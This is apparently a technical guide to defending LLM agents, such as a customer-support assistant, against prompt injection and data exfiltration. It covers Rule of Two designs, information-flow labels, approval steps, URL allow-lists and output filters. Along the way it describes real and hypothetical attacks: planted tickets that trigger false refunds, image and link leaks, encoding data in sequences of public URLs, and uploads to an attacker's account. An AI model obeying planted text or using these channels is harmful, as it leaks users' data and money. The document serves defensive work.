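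The low rates in the table apply to attacks that need a tool call the policy forbids. Limiting the agent's tools did not stop Zhang and colleagues' attacks, which mostly used tools that the task required. A false refund belongs to this group, which is harder to stop. Preventing one takes a rule about the facts of the order or about where the model got its information. The second kind of rule relies on data-flow tracking.

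### The lethal trifecta and the Rule of Two

A design can be too risky even if every tool call follows the rules for single calls. A quick test is whether the application combines private data, exposure to malicious text and a way to send data out. Willison calls this combination the lethal trifecta and blamed it for EchoLeak. Removing any one of the three prevents data theft.

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) builds on this idea. Until developers can reliably detect prompt injection, an agent should have at most two of these properties in one session:

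- A: it processes untrustworthy input.
- B: it has access to sensitive systems or private data.
- C: it can change state or communicate externally.

An agent that needs all three should not work without human approval or another reliable check. "Change state" means altering something outside the conversation, such as a database record or an account balance. Including this condition makes Meta's rule broader than Willison's. Four versions of the support assistant show the difference.

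| Version of the support assistant | Lethal trifecta | Rule of Two | Remaining danger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reads tickets and accounts, sends email | Complete | Needs supervision | Theft of customer data |
| Reads tickets and accounts, issues refunds, has no exit route | Incomplete | Needs supervision | False refunds |
| Reads tickets and accounts, cannot send or change anything | Incomplete | Passes | Misleading answers to staff |
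| Reads manuals and accounts but no tickets, sends email and issues refunds | Incomplete | Passes | Injections in account fields that customers fill in |

The trifecta is a test for data theft, so it does not cover the false refund, in which no data leaves. A developer who used it as a general safety test would approve a design that lets attackers collect refunds. The Rule of Two covers the refund if the developer counts the payment system as a sensitive system under property B. A developer who took B to mean only private data could remove the account lookup, conclude that the assistant had only A and C, and leave refunds running unsupervised.

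The last row shows how easily a developer can misjudge property A by excluding only tickets. The account fields that customers fill in are also untrusted, so the assistant passes only if code keeps them out of the context too.

A version that satisfies the rule can still do harm. The third version cannot issue a refund, but a planted ticket could cause it to report that the customer is owed one, and a member of staff might then pay it by hand. Meta states that the rule does not cover misinformation in an agent's answers, ordinary mistakes or excessive privileges.

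Meta also describes the reduction in risk as deterministic. That is true when the developer removes a tool, but less so when the agent keeps all three properties and a person approves its actions, because the protection then depends on that person's judgement.

The rule applies to sessions, which gives developers some flexibility. Meta's example is an agent that browses the internet without access to private data, then permanently loses its ability to communicate before it opens internal systems. The untrusted text is still in its context, but the agent can no longer send anything. Searching old tickets and handling refunds in separate sessions helps only if the refund session never receives text from those tickets.

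### Spending limits and human approval

Caps restrict the assistant's autonomy without requiring a person to approve each action. Suppose the payment system accepts refunds of up to $20 from the assistant without approval, with a limit of one per order and $500 a day in total. The company then loses at most $500 a day through this route, however many tickets an attacker plants. Without the daily limit, an attacker with many orders could repeat the $20 refund on each one.

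OWASP says rate limits and monitoring can reduce the damage from excessive agency but do not prevent it. They work better for limiting refunds than for limiting disclosure, because one email can contain a thousand customer records. A limit of ten emails an hour would therefore not prevent a serious leak. Eilon Cohen of Pillar Security told ReversingLabs that limiting the number of requests to the chat window is no longer enough, because one request can set off hundreds of operations. Cohen recommends budgets for each user and session, limits on the number of tool calls, and circuit breakers that halt abnormal activity.

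A person has to decide whether to allow any action above the caps. The protection this gives depends partly on what the approver sees. OpenAI recommends showing the proposed effect, the affected resource and the destination, not just the name of a familiar service. For a refund, these are the amount, the order and the card. Ordinary code should take these details from the pending tool call and the order record, because if the model writes the explanation, a planted ticket can influence the approver as well as the model. The payment system should carry out exactly the request shown, so that the model cannot change the amount after approval.

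Approvers can also stop paying attention. If one in 300 refund requests is fraudulent, someone who approves them all without looking is right 299 times and may never learn about the mistake. Meta warns that a design can satisfy the Rule of Two and still fail because a user blindly confirms a warning. Neither Meta nor OpenAI reports how often this happens, so a company should not assume any particular detection rate. It could measure its own by occasionally inserting a harmless test request that staff should refuse.

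Asking less often should help. In Shi and colleagues' AgentDojo tests, only 6% of policy updates needed approval. That is a share of updates, not of tasks. If updates were independent, a task with ten of them would interrupt the user at least once in

1 − 0.94¹⁰ ≈ 46%

of cases. These are also difficult decisions, because a legitimate need for a new tool and an attacker's request for one can both come from the same retrieved email.

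OpenAI's checklist calls for an independent check before an agent sends funds, changes records or contacts customers. The amount of money is not the only consideration. In OpenAI's example, an agent that processes invoices notices that a subscription is about to lapse and tries to renew it. The supplier and the price are both within its limits, but renewal commits the company to a contract, which was not part of the task. For the support assistant, a reasonable division would be:

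| Action | Treatment |
|---|---|
| Search the manuals | Automatic |
| Look up the account on the open case | Automatic, with a credential for that account only |
| Refund of up to $20 that matches the order record | Automatic, within the daily cap |
| Larger refund, or a second refund on one order | Approval in the payment system |
| Email to the customer on the ticket | Staff member reads the draft and sends it |
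| Email to any other address | Blocked, with no option to approve |

Blocking the last action outright protects staff from being talked into it, and gives them one less warning to read.

Human approval also comes too late to prevent some harm. OpenAI describes an agent that reads customer cases and drafts replies. A person who checks each reply controls that message, but the agent has already read sensitive records, and the data could still leave by other routes. Nobody is there to approve actions during overnight jobs, and Meta acknowledges that human approval may be disruptive or ineffective for background processes. An overnight job could instead prepare refunds for staff to review in the morning.

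Maccherone expects the industry to respond to OWASP's advice by adding ever more approval steps, and told ReversingLabs that this cannot make an agent secure. An agent generates its behaviour afresh each time it runs, so nobody can approve that behaviour in advance. Maccherone would put the effort into detecting failures quickly and correcting their causes. The unpredictability is a good argument against trying to certify everything an agent might do, but a payment system can refuse a $900 refund without predicting what the agent will do. Fast detection also helps less with leaked customer records than with false payments, because a company may be able to recover the money but cannot undo the disclosure once a stranger has read the records.

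## Tracking untrusted and confidential data up to the tool call

A trainee on the support desk may issue an $80 refund, so the payment system will also accept one that the assistant requests because of instructions in a planted ticket. The application can refuse that refund only if it has recorded that the ticket influenced the request. Emails raise the same problem, because the assistant may write to customers but should not send them information from an internal note.

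Several designs from 2025 and 2026 track where data came from and who may see it, and most use ordinary code to check both before a tool runs. One set of rules can then cover injection, disclosure and excessive agency, but the assistant completes fewer tasks on its own.

### Separating planning from reading

*Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) starts from the principle that untrusted text must be unable to trigger any consequential action once a model has read it. The simplest way to achieve this is to choose the actions before the model reads the text.

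In the plan-then-execute pattern, the model writes a fixed list of tool calls from the user's request before it reads anything from outside. *Architecting Resilient LLM Agents* (2025) recommends keeping the plan unchanged after that. Suppose an employee asks the support assistant to email a customer a summary of how to fix a fault. The plan is to search the manuals and tickets, write the summary and send it to the address on the account. A ticket planted by an attacker cannot add a refund, because the plan is fixed and contains none. The ticket can still change what the email tells the customer, because a model writes the summary after reading it.

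In the dual-model pattern, which Simon Willison proposed in 2023, a privileged model plans the task and requests tool calls but never reads untrusted text, while a quarantined model reads that text but has no tools. When the quarantined model writes a summary, ordinary code stores it in a variable and gives the privileged model only the variable's name. The privileged model can then request an email containing that variable, and the code inserts the summary when the tool runs.

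Beurer-Kellner and colleagues describe six patterns in all:

| Pattern | How it works | What planted text can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Action selector | The model picks from a fixed list of actions and never reads the results | Nothing, but the model cannot answer from documents |
| Plan-then-execute | The model fixes its tool calls before reading outside text | Change the content of the planned calls |
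| Map-reduce | A model without tools reads each document separately and returns a restricted result, such as yes or no | Falsify the result for its own document |
| Dual model | One model plans, and another reads | Falsify the quarantined model's output |
| Code-then-execute | The model writes a program that calls tools and quarantined models | Change values that the program handles |
| Context minimisation | The application removes the user's question from the context before the model writes its answer | Anything it could do before, since this targets instructions in the question |

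The action selector is too strict for RAG, where retrieved documents are meant to shape the answer. Map-reduce suits tasks such as collecting this month's invoices. An attacker can get a malicious file counted as an invoice, but could have done the same by submitting a fake invoice.

Separating the privileged and quarantined models does not by itself protect confidential data. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (Dongol, 2026) assumes that an attacker can fully control the quarantined model's answer, which may draw on everything that model was given. If the support assistant gives the quarantined model a ticket and an internal note together, the ticket can make the model copy the note into its summary. The privileged model then emails the summary to the customer without reading it. To prevent this, the application needs a record of what went into the summary.

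### Labels for trust and for readers

Information-flow control, which researchers have studied since the 1970s, labels data and passes the labels on to everything derived from it. An integrity label records whether the data is trusted, which usually depends on whether an outsider could have written it. A confidentiality label records who may read it.

Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, combine labels conservatively. A result made from *x* and *y* is untrusted if either of them is untrusted, and, as with indexed summaries of several documents, only people who may read both may read the result:

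readers(*x* and *y*) = readers(*x*) ∩ readers(*y*)

Suppose the support assistant answers a question from a customer's ticket and an internal note. The ticket is untrusted, and both staff and that customer may read it. The note is trusted, and only staff may read it. The answer is therefore untrusted, and its permitted readers are

{staff, customer} ∩ {staff} = {staff}

Before a tool sends data anywhere, ordinary code checks that every recipient is a permitted reader. The application can show this answer to staff but cannot email it to the customer. The label depends on what the model read, so the rule holds even if the model has paraphrased the note, which a filter on wording could miss.

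The same rule prevents honest mistakes. In an example from Microsoft's *Information-flow control*, Alex asks an agent to deal with unanswered emails. One is from Priya and contains a preview of the quarterly sales figures. Another is from Marco, who is curious about the figures but isn't allowed to see them yet. Once the agent has read both emails, only Alex is permitted to read its reply, so the agent cannot send the reply to Marco by itself. It could do so if Priya had copied Marco on her email.

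A second rule covers actions such as refunds. The tool runs only if the model requested it in a trusted context, meaning one with no untrusted text in it. Together, the rules give these results in the support assistant:

| Action | What the model has read | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Show the answer to staff | Ticket and internal note | Allowed |
| Email the answer to the customer | Ticket and internal note | Blocked, because the customer may not read the note |
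| Email the answer to the customer | Ticket and public manual | Allowed |
| Refund $80 | Ticket | Blocked, because the ticket is untrusted |
| Refund $80 | Only the staff member's request | Allowed |

The application can also pass a blocked action to a person for approval.

In the table, an email needs to satisfy only one of the two rules. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) uses this policy for tools that send data out. Staff can then deliberately send a customer an internal note, provided the model has read nothing untrusted. A planted ticket can at most make the assistant email people information they were already entitled to see. Requiring both rules would be safer, but the assistant could then never email a customer after reading their ticket, which is a large part of its job.

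### CaMeL and its fixed program

CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues published in 2025, adds labels to the code-then-execute pattern. *CaMeLoT* (2026), a successor, describes its parts. For the request to email a customer a summary of a fix, they would work as follows:

1. A privileged model reads the request and writes a program in a restricted form of Python. The program fetches the ticket, searches the manuals, obtains a summary, looks up the customer's address and sends the email.
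2. An interpreter, which is ordinary code, runs the program and calls the tools.
3. When the program needs something from free text, such as the summary, the interpreter gives the text to a quarantined model and stores the result.
4. The interpreter tags every value with its sources and permitted readers.
5. Before each tool call, the interpreter checks the tags against the tool's policy.

If the program took the customer's address from the ticket instead of the account record, an attacker could plant a ticket containing a different one. The tags would still prevent a leak. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) explains that CaMeL blocks unauthorised data flows even when an attacker has altered the recipient.

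CaMeL is designed to guarantee that planted text cannot add tool calls to the program, and that data goes only where the policies allow. According to Kolluri and colleagues, it assumes that the user, the planning model and the tools' own code are trustworthy, and that only the data sources may contain attacks. The tags and policies also have to be correct.

Reports vary widely on how much CaMeL reduces task performance. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* describes its performance as comparable to that of an undefended agent. When He, Zhu and colleagues (2026) reran CaMeL on 92 tasks from the AgentDojo benchmark for *AttriGuard*, it stopped every attack, but the share of tasks completed fell from 57.6% to 38.0% with Gemini 2.5 Flash and from 59.8% to 37.0% with Llama 3.3 70B. With Gemini, the average time per task while under attack rose from 11 to 165 seconds.

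He and colleagues were promoting a rival defence, but Zhang and colleagues measured an even lower completion rate for CaMeL. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026), which extends CaMeL to systems of several agents, predicts that this loss of completed tasks will shrink as models get better at planning and writing code. *CaMeLoT* adds temporal logic, a notation for rules about the order of events, so that developers can verify a program before it runs.

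### FIDES and its hidden variables

CaMeL's planner writes its program before it knows what the tools will return. FIDES, which Costa and colleagues developed at Microsoft, is more flexible because its planner chooses one tool call at a time. The planner's context also has labels, which normally start as trusted and public. When a tool returns something with a label more restrictive than the context's, ordinary code puts it in a variable and shows the planner only the variable's name. The planner might see a ticket's number and date but not its text.

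The planner can pass the variable directly to another tool, or query a quarantined model about it and store the answer in a new variable. It can also read the text in the variable, but its context then becomes untrusted, and any later refund request fails the check.

FIDES can also restrict the quarantined model's answer to a fixed form. If the question is whether a ticket reports a failed export, the answer can only be yes or no. One bit is too little to hold an instruction, so a policy can let the planner read the answer and still take consequential actions. A planted ticket can still make the answer wrong, which hardly matters if the planner's next step is to search the export guide, but would matter a great deal if the question were whether the customer deserves a refund. Costa and colleagues left this feature out of their tests because few of the tasks needed it.

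For confidential data, FIDES guarantees a property called explicit secrecy. This means that if the same sequence of steps runs on two versions of a company's data that differ only in their secrets, the results must look the same to an outsider.

The definition holds the sequence of steps fixed, so it does not cover what an outsider could learn from the agent's choice of steps. For example, if the assistant emails customers only when an internal note marks them as likely to leave, receiving an email reveals the mark, whatever the email contains. Costa and colleagues accept this gap because closing it would require banning almost every outgoing call after the agent reads a secret.

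In the researchers' AgentDojo tests with GPT-4o, 152 attacks succeeded against an agent with no defence. None succeeded against FIDES, excluding three that the benchmark wrongly counted as successes. The guarantee depends on the policy checks. When the researchers switched these off but kept the variables, 21 attacks succeeded because the planner could open an untrusted variable and carry on.

The next table gives the share of tasks that GPT-4o completed when there was no attack. "Labels alone" means an agent with labels and policy checks but no variables. The last column is the share of tasks where the right tool calls depend on what earlier calls return.

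| Tasks | No defence | Labels alone | FIDES | Depend on returned data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Office | 75.0% | 37.0% | 59.0% | 5.0% |
| Travel | 70.0% | 73.0% | 41.0% | 10.0% |
| Banking | 98.8% | 37.5% | 52.5% | 43.8% |
| Slack | 93.3% | 20.0% | 47.6% | 42.9% |

Variables recovered much of the task completion lost with labels alone, except in travel. The travel policies let many tools run in an untrusted context as long as nothing confidential leaked, so labels alone did not reduce completion there, but GPT-4o often mishandled the variables. With o1, a stronger reasoning model, FIDES completed 68% of the travel tasks. A better model cannot recover all the lost task completion, because many of the banking tasks require the agent to read a file and follow its instructions, which the policy forbids.

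### When the next step depends on retrieved text

RAG applications have this difficulty more often than most, because retrieval brings text from several authors into the context at once. Suppose customers wrote a tenth of the chunks in the support assistant's knowledge base, and each search returns five at random. The probability that at least one is untrusted is

1 − 0.9⁵ ≈ 41%

If each retrieved chunk independently has a 10% chance of being untrusted, a set of ten has a 65% chance of containing at least one untrusted chunk. Microsoft's *Stop prompt injection from hijacking your agent* (2026) says that once untrusted text enters a run, the rest of the run stays untrusted unless the developer explicitly removes the text. Confidentiality labels spread in the same way. If one of ten chunks comes from an internal note, the application cannot email the answer to a customer, even if the model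 did not use the note.

The support assistant could reduce the problem by searching manuals and tickets separately, so that the planner reads the manuals directly and leaves the tickets in variables. That would work when staff ask for a known fix, but not when they ask the assistant to do whatever the customer needs, because the next step then depends on the ticket's contents.

Kolluri and colleagues argue that earlier studies overstated how much these defences reduce the number of tasks an agent can complete. Those studies compared a defended agent without human help to an undefended one that could act freely, whereas real products often ask a person before each consequential action. They therefore measured how many tasks an agent completed without needing any approval. With the model o3-mini, an agent that asked before every consequential action completed 24.3% of tasks without approval.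 Labels alone raised this to 35.5%, and FIDES raised it to 50.1%.

Prudentia, the paper's own extension of FIDES, reached 59.1%. It tells the planner about the labels and policies so that it can avoid opening variables unnecessarily. With o4-mini, Prudentia needed about half as many approvals as FIDES across all the tasks (19.2 compared with 36.8), but completed slightly fewer tasks. These results assume that people approve every legitimate action and reject every malicious one.

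Prudentia can also ask a person to endorse a piece of text, which relabels the text as trusted. If an email contains a to-do list with ten items, one endorsement can replace ten approvals. However, if the person overlooks an instruction hidden in the email, they endorse that too. Separate approvals would have given them another chance to notice it.

On WASP, a benchmark for agents that use websites, Prudentia blocked every attack and needed no approvals. WASP's tasks were unusually favourable because the agent only had to comment on or upvote a post, and neither action depended on the post's content.

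A stricter option is to remove tools during the session. Dongol proved that if, no later than the first untrusted read, the application withdraws every tool an injection could call and never restores them, an injection can leak only what the same agent would have disclosed without it. The proof covers injections that each trigger one tool call, and an attacker who can see the agent's messages but not their timing.

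The timing of the withdrawal matters because a model that has read a ticket and then a confidential note can send the note if it still has its email tool. Withdrawing the tool also leaves the support assistant unable to email anyone after reading a ticket. Dongol points out that a system that refuses every call would count as secure under this definition, so developers have to test separately whether the system still completes its tasks.

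### Testing whether retrieved text caused the call

AttriGuard, a defence by He and colleagues, lets the model read retrieved text and then tests whether that text caused a tool call. When the agent proposes a call, the application runs the model again with the same request and earlier actions, but with the retrieved text rewritten to weaken any commands. A second model does the rewriting. It turns structured data into ordinary sentences and instructions into descriptions of what the text says, so that "You should send the report" becomes a statement that, according to the text, someone should send the report.

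If the agent requests the same call again, the application runs it. If the agent no longer requests that tool, the application blocks the call and warns the agent of a possible injection. If the tool is the same but its arguments differ, another model checks whether the call still fits the user's request.

Suppose a staff member asks the support assistant to email a customer the fix for a failed export, and a planted ticket contains a demand for a refund. The second run should still include the email, because the staff member asked for it, but not the refund, which came only from the ticket.

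AttriGuard stopped all the fixed attacks in He and colleagues' comparison and had much smaller drawbacks than CaMeL. The agent completed 67.4% of the tasks with Gemini and 54.4% with Llama, and took about 32 seconds per task with Gemini. With Gemini, it completed nine more of the 92 tasks than the undefended agent did, which may be due partly to chance and partly to an extra instruction that AttriGuard gives the agent about grouping its tool calls.

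Unlike CaMeL and FIDES, AttriGuard is a model-reliant defence and offers no guarantee. In an adaptive attack on 61 test cases, with up to 200 attempts at each, the attacker succeeded in four cases with Gemini and six with Llama. Every successful attack aimed to make the agent visit a particular website, which can pass for a sensible step in many tasks. A false refund might also pass for one if staff had asked the assistant to resolve the customer's complaint.

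He et al. also excluded tasks in which the user tells the agent to follow outside text, such as completing a to-do list from a file. AttriGuard cannot help there, because the user's request already justifies any action the file calls for. AttriGuard also has no confidentiality labels. If Alex's agent tried to answer Marco with the sales figures, the call might well survive the second run, because Alex had asked it to deal with unanswered emails.

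### False answers and wrong labels

None of these designs ensures that the assistant's answers are true. Costa and colleagues note that a planted email could make the quarantined model return an empty summary, and their policies treat replies to the user as harmless. So the policy checks would not catch a false report that a customer is owed a refund, and a trainee could then pay the refund by hand. The application could at least show staff that the answer draws on text from a customer.

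Labels can also be wrong, for example when an employee pastes a customer's text into an internal note. Microsoft's labels for GitHub have a similar weakness because they treat everything in a private repository as trusted. Costa and colleagues suggest that a system might relabel a document as trusted after a classifier clears it. This would let more tasks through, but an attack that fooled the classifier would also pass the integrity checks.

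Missing labels are harder to notice. In May 2026, Microsoft released an experimental version of FIDES in Agent Framework, its toolkit for building agents. According to the announcement, output from an unlabelled tool counts as trusted and public. Microsoft's documentation lists the default as untrusted and public, so developers should check which one their version uses. Treating the output as untrusted is safer against injection, but neither default protects confidential data. If a developer forgot to label a tool that reads a customer database, the records it returned would count as public and pass any check on who may read them.

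Agent Framework also has only three confidentiality levels: public, private and user identity. The support assistant needs to specify that one customer may read a ticket and another may not, which these levels cannot express. Microsoft's separate prototype for connecting agents to outside tools supports lists of readers.

Attackers may also learn from timing. In one of Dongol's examples, a user approves the exact text of a reply, and an injection triggers an attempt to send a secret before the reply is sent. The attempt succeeds only if the secret is identical to the approved reply, and the message then leaves one step early. An attacker who can measure that difference learns whether the two match.

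A more practical gap is that the checks usually run before tool calls, so they would miss a confidential value that the browser sends out in an image's address when it displays an answer. Microsoft suggests treating links to any host not on an approved list as a public channel, so that the confidentiality rule applies to them too.

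## Closing the routes by which data can leave

A check on tool calls can miss data that leaks through images, links, generated files and previews. To close these routes, developers have to find out which program makes each outgoing request, because a rule for one program does not apply to another.

### Who makes the request

| Exit route | Who makes the outgoing request | Rule that can stop it |
|---|---|---|
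| The answer itself | The channel that delivers it to other readers | Check that every reader may see the sources |
| Link | The user's browser, after a click | Remove or rewrite links before display |
| Automatically loaded image | The user's browser, without a click | Remove images before display, and set a content security policy |
| Tool parameter | The application's server, or the service behind the tool | Fix the permitted recipients and destinations in code |
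| Generated file | Any program that opens or scans the file | Remove outside references before saving |
| Code execution | The sandbox | Block network access, or send it through a proxy outside the sandbox |
| Background service | A server that previews, scans or indexes text | Switch off fetching, or restrict that server's network access |

An application can leak data through tool parameters without contacting an outside website. The Hacker News' *Google Gemini Prompt Injection Flaw Exposed Private Calendar Data via Malicious Invites* (2026) describes a flaw that Miggo Security found. After reading a malicious invitation, Gemini wrote a summary of the user's private meetings into a new calendar event, which the attacker could read under many companies' settings. A list of permitted websites would not have helped, because the data never left Google Calendar. To prevent the leak, the application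 would have had to check who could read the new event.

A tool that seems only to retrieve information can also send it out. *Exploiting Web Search Tools of AI Agents for Data Exfiltration* (2025) demonstrates this with an agent whose web search tool sent data from a company's knowledge base to an outside server.

Background services are easy to overlook because they often belong to another company. If the support assistant posts its answers in Slack, Slack's servers fetch their links to build previews. PromptArmor points out that the preview makes the same kind of request as a click, so data can leave as soon as the assistant replies. Willison (2024) says in *The dangers of AI agents unfurling hyperlinks* that an application can switch off previews for the messages it posts to Slack.

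Most of these routes fall under improper output handling. OWASP's *LLM05:2025 Improper Output Handling* advises developers to treat the model like any other user and validate what it passes to other systems. In the 2026 ranking, the category had the largest drop, to tenth place, although that edition added automatic fetching to it. Invicti attributes the drop to the growing urgency of the other risks. The low rank is a poor guide for an application that holds confidential data, because an attacker who controls the model still needs a way to get the data out.

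### Links and images

A web address names the server to contact, called the host, and usually adds a path and parameters. The browser sends the path and parameters to the server, which commonly logs them. If the support assistant displayed an image whose address ended in "order=4471", the server's owner could read that order number in the log, even if the image did not exist. The host name can also carry data, because the owner of a domain can receive requests for any name that ends in it.

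The first defence is to remove links and images that point to unapproved hosts. EchoLeak got past such a filter by using a link notation that the filter did not recognise. Developers can avoid this by converting the answer to HTML before filtering it. Every link then becomes the same kind of element, whatever its original notation, so the filter can inspect them all. It can delete an unapproved link or replace it with plain text that shows the full address.

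The application is safer still if the model never writes addresses. The support assistant's model could cite "source 3", and ordinary code could insert the address stored with that chunk. Since the address existed before the conversation, it cannot contain data from the conversation.

A content security policy is a second defence in case the filter misses something. With the page, the application's server sends the policy, which lists the hosts from which the browser may load each type of content. The rule *img-src 'self'*, for example, allows images only from the application's own host. The policy does not stop a user from following a link to another site, so links still need their own filter.

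Vendors have used these defences for several years, but with gaps. The security researcher Johann Rehberger reported the image route to OpenAI and Microsoft in early 2023, according to *OpenAI Explains URL-Based Data Exfiltration Mitigations in New Paper*, a post on his blog, Embrace The Red. Microsoft fixed it in Bing Chat that May with a content security policy. OpenAI added a check on addresses in December, but left it out of its macOS and iOS apps. Microsoft (2025) states that it deterministically blocks image leaks and certain untrusted links, and looks for variants of each reported flaw. Checkmarx nevertheless found that image requests could leak data from both Microsoft Copilot Chat and Google Gemini.

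The filter has to cover every screen that displays the model's text. PromptArmor describes an application that blocked a malicious image in an answer, but OpenAI's API log viewer could still leak the data. A developer who opened the log to see why the application blocked the answer could complete the attack.

### Lists of permitted destinations

trackr.live's *The Model Writes the URL That Leaks Your Data* argues that security teams should put the boundary at the outgoing request. An attacker can phrase an injection in endless ways, but an application contacts a fairly small number of hosts, which a developer can list.

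Lan, Kaul and colleagues (2026), in *Silent Egress*, measured how well such a list works. They gave an agent a secret and asked it to summarise malicious web pages. The agent, built on a small open model, sent data to the attacker's server in 423 of 480 runs. They then tested each defence in 30 runs of the simplest attack:

| Defence | Runs in which the agent tried to leak | Runs in which data left |
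|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 100% |
| Delimiters around the page's text | 100% | 100% |
| Stricter system prompt | 67% | 67% |
| List of permitted domains | 100% | 0% |

The list of permitted domains stopped every leak without changing the model's behaviour. However, the researchers deliberately chose a server outside the list, so they did not test what happens when an attacker can use a permitted domain. Another rule, which they call redirect detection, also stopped every leak, but it actually checks for suspicious names. These include the word "collect", which appeared in the test server's address, and an attacker could choose another word.

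Many legitimate sites redirect visitors to other sites. OpenAI's *Keeping your data safe when an AI agent clicks a link* (2026) explains that if only the first address is checked, a redirect can send the request on to an attacker's server. Code that fetches pages can refuse redirects or check each new address before following it.

Checking redirects does not help if the permitted server fetches the attacker's address itself, as Teams and Bing did in the attacks on Copilot. The browser communicates only with the permitted server, so it cannot detect that server's request to the attacker's address.

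The image policy that Ravia published for Copilot had dozens of entries, many covering every subdomain of a Microsoft service. An attacker needed only one of those servers to relay data. The support assistant's policy could permit a single image host that serves stored files and cannot fetch anything.

Data can also leave through a permitted service if the attacker has an account with it. Claude Cowork is an Anthropic agent that works with files on the user's computer and runs code in a sandbox. The Decoder's *Claude Cowork hit with file-stealing prompt injection days after Anthropic's launch* reports that PromptArmor found such a leak two days after Cowork's preview went live in January 2026. The sandbox could contact Anthropic's domain, which accepts file uploads, and a planted document led the agent to upload a confidential file to the attacker's Anthropic account. To block the upload,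 the network rule would have had to check the account as well as the domain.

### Addresses that are already public

OpenAI also argues that people visit so many sites that a strict list of trusted ones produces frequent warnings, which users learn to click through. It therefore checks the exact address instead. An independent crawler with no access to users' conversations records public addresses. ChatGPT may fetch an address automatically if the crawler has already recorded it, since such an address is unlikely to contain one user's private data.

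If the address is new, the agent tries another site or the user sees a warning. OpenAI's *Designing agents to resist prompt injection* says the user may also see what information the request would send. The same mechanism covers page visits in OpenAI's Atlas browser and searches in Deep Research.

This check leaves a smaller leak, because the choice between public addresses can itself convey information. If an attacker can observe requests to *n* pages and the agent makes *k* requests in order, the number of possible messages is

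*n*ᵏ

Five requests, each to one of 1,000 pages, can form 1,000⁵ = 10¹⁵ different sequences, enough to encode any 15-digit number. They can also encode a 16-digit payment card number, because its last digit is a checksum calculated from the other 15.

Researchers have shown that this works in practice with ZombieAgent, an attack that leaked data from ChatGPT through a set of addresses prepared in advance (The Hacker News, *Researchers Reveal Reprompt Attack Allowing Single-Click Data Exfiltration From Microsoft Copilot*, 2026). Embrace The Red suggests that an agent should not visit the same address twice in a session. An attacker with only a few dozen pages would then find it difficult to send long messages, but the rule hardly affects the example above, where five different pages are enough. Limiting automatic requests would help more, because allowing two instead of five reduces the number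 of possible messages to one million.

Anthropic also designed Claude's web-fetching tool to prevent data from leaking through URLs. Willison was impressed by the design, but reports that Ayush Paul found a vulnerability in it in 2026.

Data can leak without being sent to any address. Microsoft notes that if an attacker can observe whether the application calls a particular tool, the call itself can reveal one bit of information, such as whether a customer has an overdue bill. A filter that inspects the call's content would not detect this leak.

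### Network limits on generated code

The safest sandbox for code execution has no network connection. If the code needs data from outside, the application can fetch it beforehand and put it in the sandbox as a file. If the code must connect to the network itself, a proxy can enforce the list of permitted destinations. The proxy should run outside the sandbox, where the generated code cannot change its settings.

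The limits also have to cover DNS, the system that translates host names into numerical addresses. A DNS lookup is a separate request that contains the host name, so it can carry data even if the sandbox blocks the connection that would normally follow. Lan and colleagues did not test this route.

In one of the ReLeak attacks, data left a sandbox that Microsoft's documentation described as closed to outgoing traffic. Developers should therefore test a sandbox's network limits themselves, for example by checking whether a harmless program running inside it can reach a server they control.

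Previewing a generated web page runs its code as well as displaying it. In June 2026 OpenAI introduced Lockdown Mode, an optional ChatGPT setting that limits outgoing requests to reduce leaks from prompt injection. The Hacker News' *Researchers Bypass ChatGPT Lockdown Mode to Exfiltrate Chats Without User Interaction* (2026) reports that the security company Check Point used the preview to send data out despite this setting. ChatGPT ran the preview in a sandbox, but the sandbox allowed pop-up windows and did not restrict their contents. In the desktop application, data could leave without the user clicking anything. OpenAI fixed the flaw on 18 September. Developers who do not need live previews can avoid the problem by displaying generated pages as plain text.

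### Filters that inspect the content

The defences so far mostly restrict where data can go. An output filter inspects the data itself, which helps when the destination is legitimate, as with an email to a customer.

Exact matching compares the output with a list of known secrets, such as API keys. It is fast and has almost no false positives, but it finds only the text on the list. Suppose an internal note says "The picnic is on 14 June", and the filter blocks that sentence:

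| Output | Change | Does the filter block it? |
|---|---|---|
| The picnic is on 14 June | None | Yes |
| Le pique-nique est le 14 juin | Translation | No |
| We are eating outdoors the day after 13 June | Paraphrase | No |
| Uif qjdojd jt po 14 Kvof | Each letter replaced by the next in the alphabet | No |

All four lines give the reader the same date. The filter could reverse common encodings before it compares the texts, but a model can follow a newly invented one. The model can also split a secret across several messages, as Lan and colleagues' agent did, so that no message contains all of it. Exact matching works better for passwords and keys than for facts, because a model can't paraphrase a password, though it can still encode or split one.

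Pattern matching finds data with a recognisable form even if the value is not on a list. A filter for payment cards can look for 16 digits and then verify the checksum. Only one random 16-digit number in ten passes, so the checksum removes about 90% of false alarms from data such as order numbers. Email addresses are harder to filter because the support assistant has good reasons to mention them. Its filter could allow the address of the customer whose case is open and block all others.

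Classifiers assess whether a text discloses something confidential, so they can detect it even in a translation or paraphrase. However, they are model-reliant, and an attacker may influence the text they assess. They also need information about what is confidential, because a sentence giving the date of an unannounced merger can look much like one giving the date of a harmless picnic.

Where the application puts the filter matters as much as the filtering method. In 95% of the successful attacks in Lan and colleagues' study, the agent's final answer looked harmless because the agent had sent the secret out in a tool call. A filter that checked only final answers would have missed those attacks.

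The filter also has to run on every request. The consumer version of Copilot applied its leak safeguards only to the first request, and The Hacker News reports that Varonis' Reprompt attack got data out by repeating the request. Microsoft has since fixed this.

SearchLeak showed that timing matters too, because the browser displayed part of the answer before the sanitiser ran. An application that displays text as the model writes it can still match secrets of up to *L* characters if it holds back the last *L* − 1 characters until more text arrives. For a 40-character key, the user would see the answer 39 characters late.

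Lan and colleagues' results for content filters are hard to interpret. The agent tried to leak the secret in every run without a defence, in 23% of runs with a keyword filter, and in none with a filter for random-looking text. Both filters inspect a request after the model has written it, so they should not affect how often the agent tries. No data leaked in either filter test, but the filters may not be the reason.

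### Marker strings

A marker string is a random string that a developer plants in confidential text to reveal leaks. Ordinary code then searches outgoing messages, tool calls and logs for it. A marker of 32 random hexadecimal characters has 2¹²⁸ possible values, so it will practically never appear by chance. If each document has its own marker, a match also shows which document leaked. The application can block a message that contains a marker, but if the marker turns up in an old log, staff learn only that data has already left.

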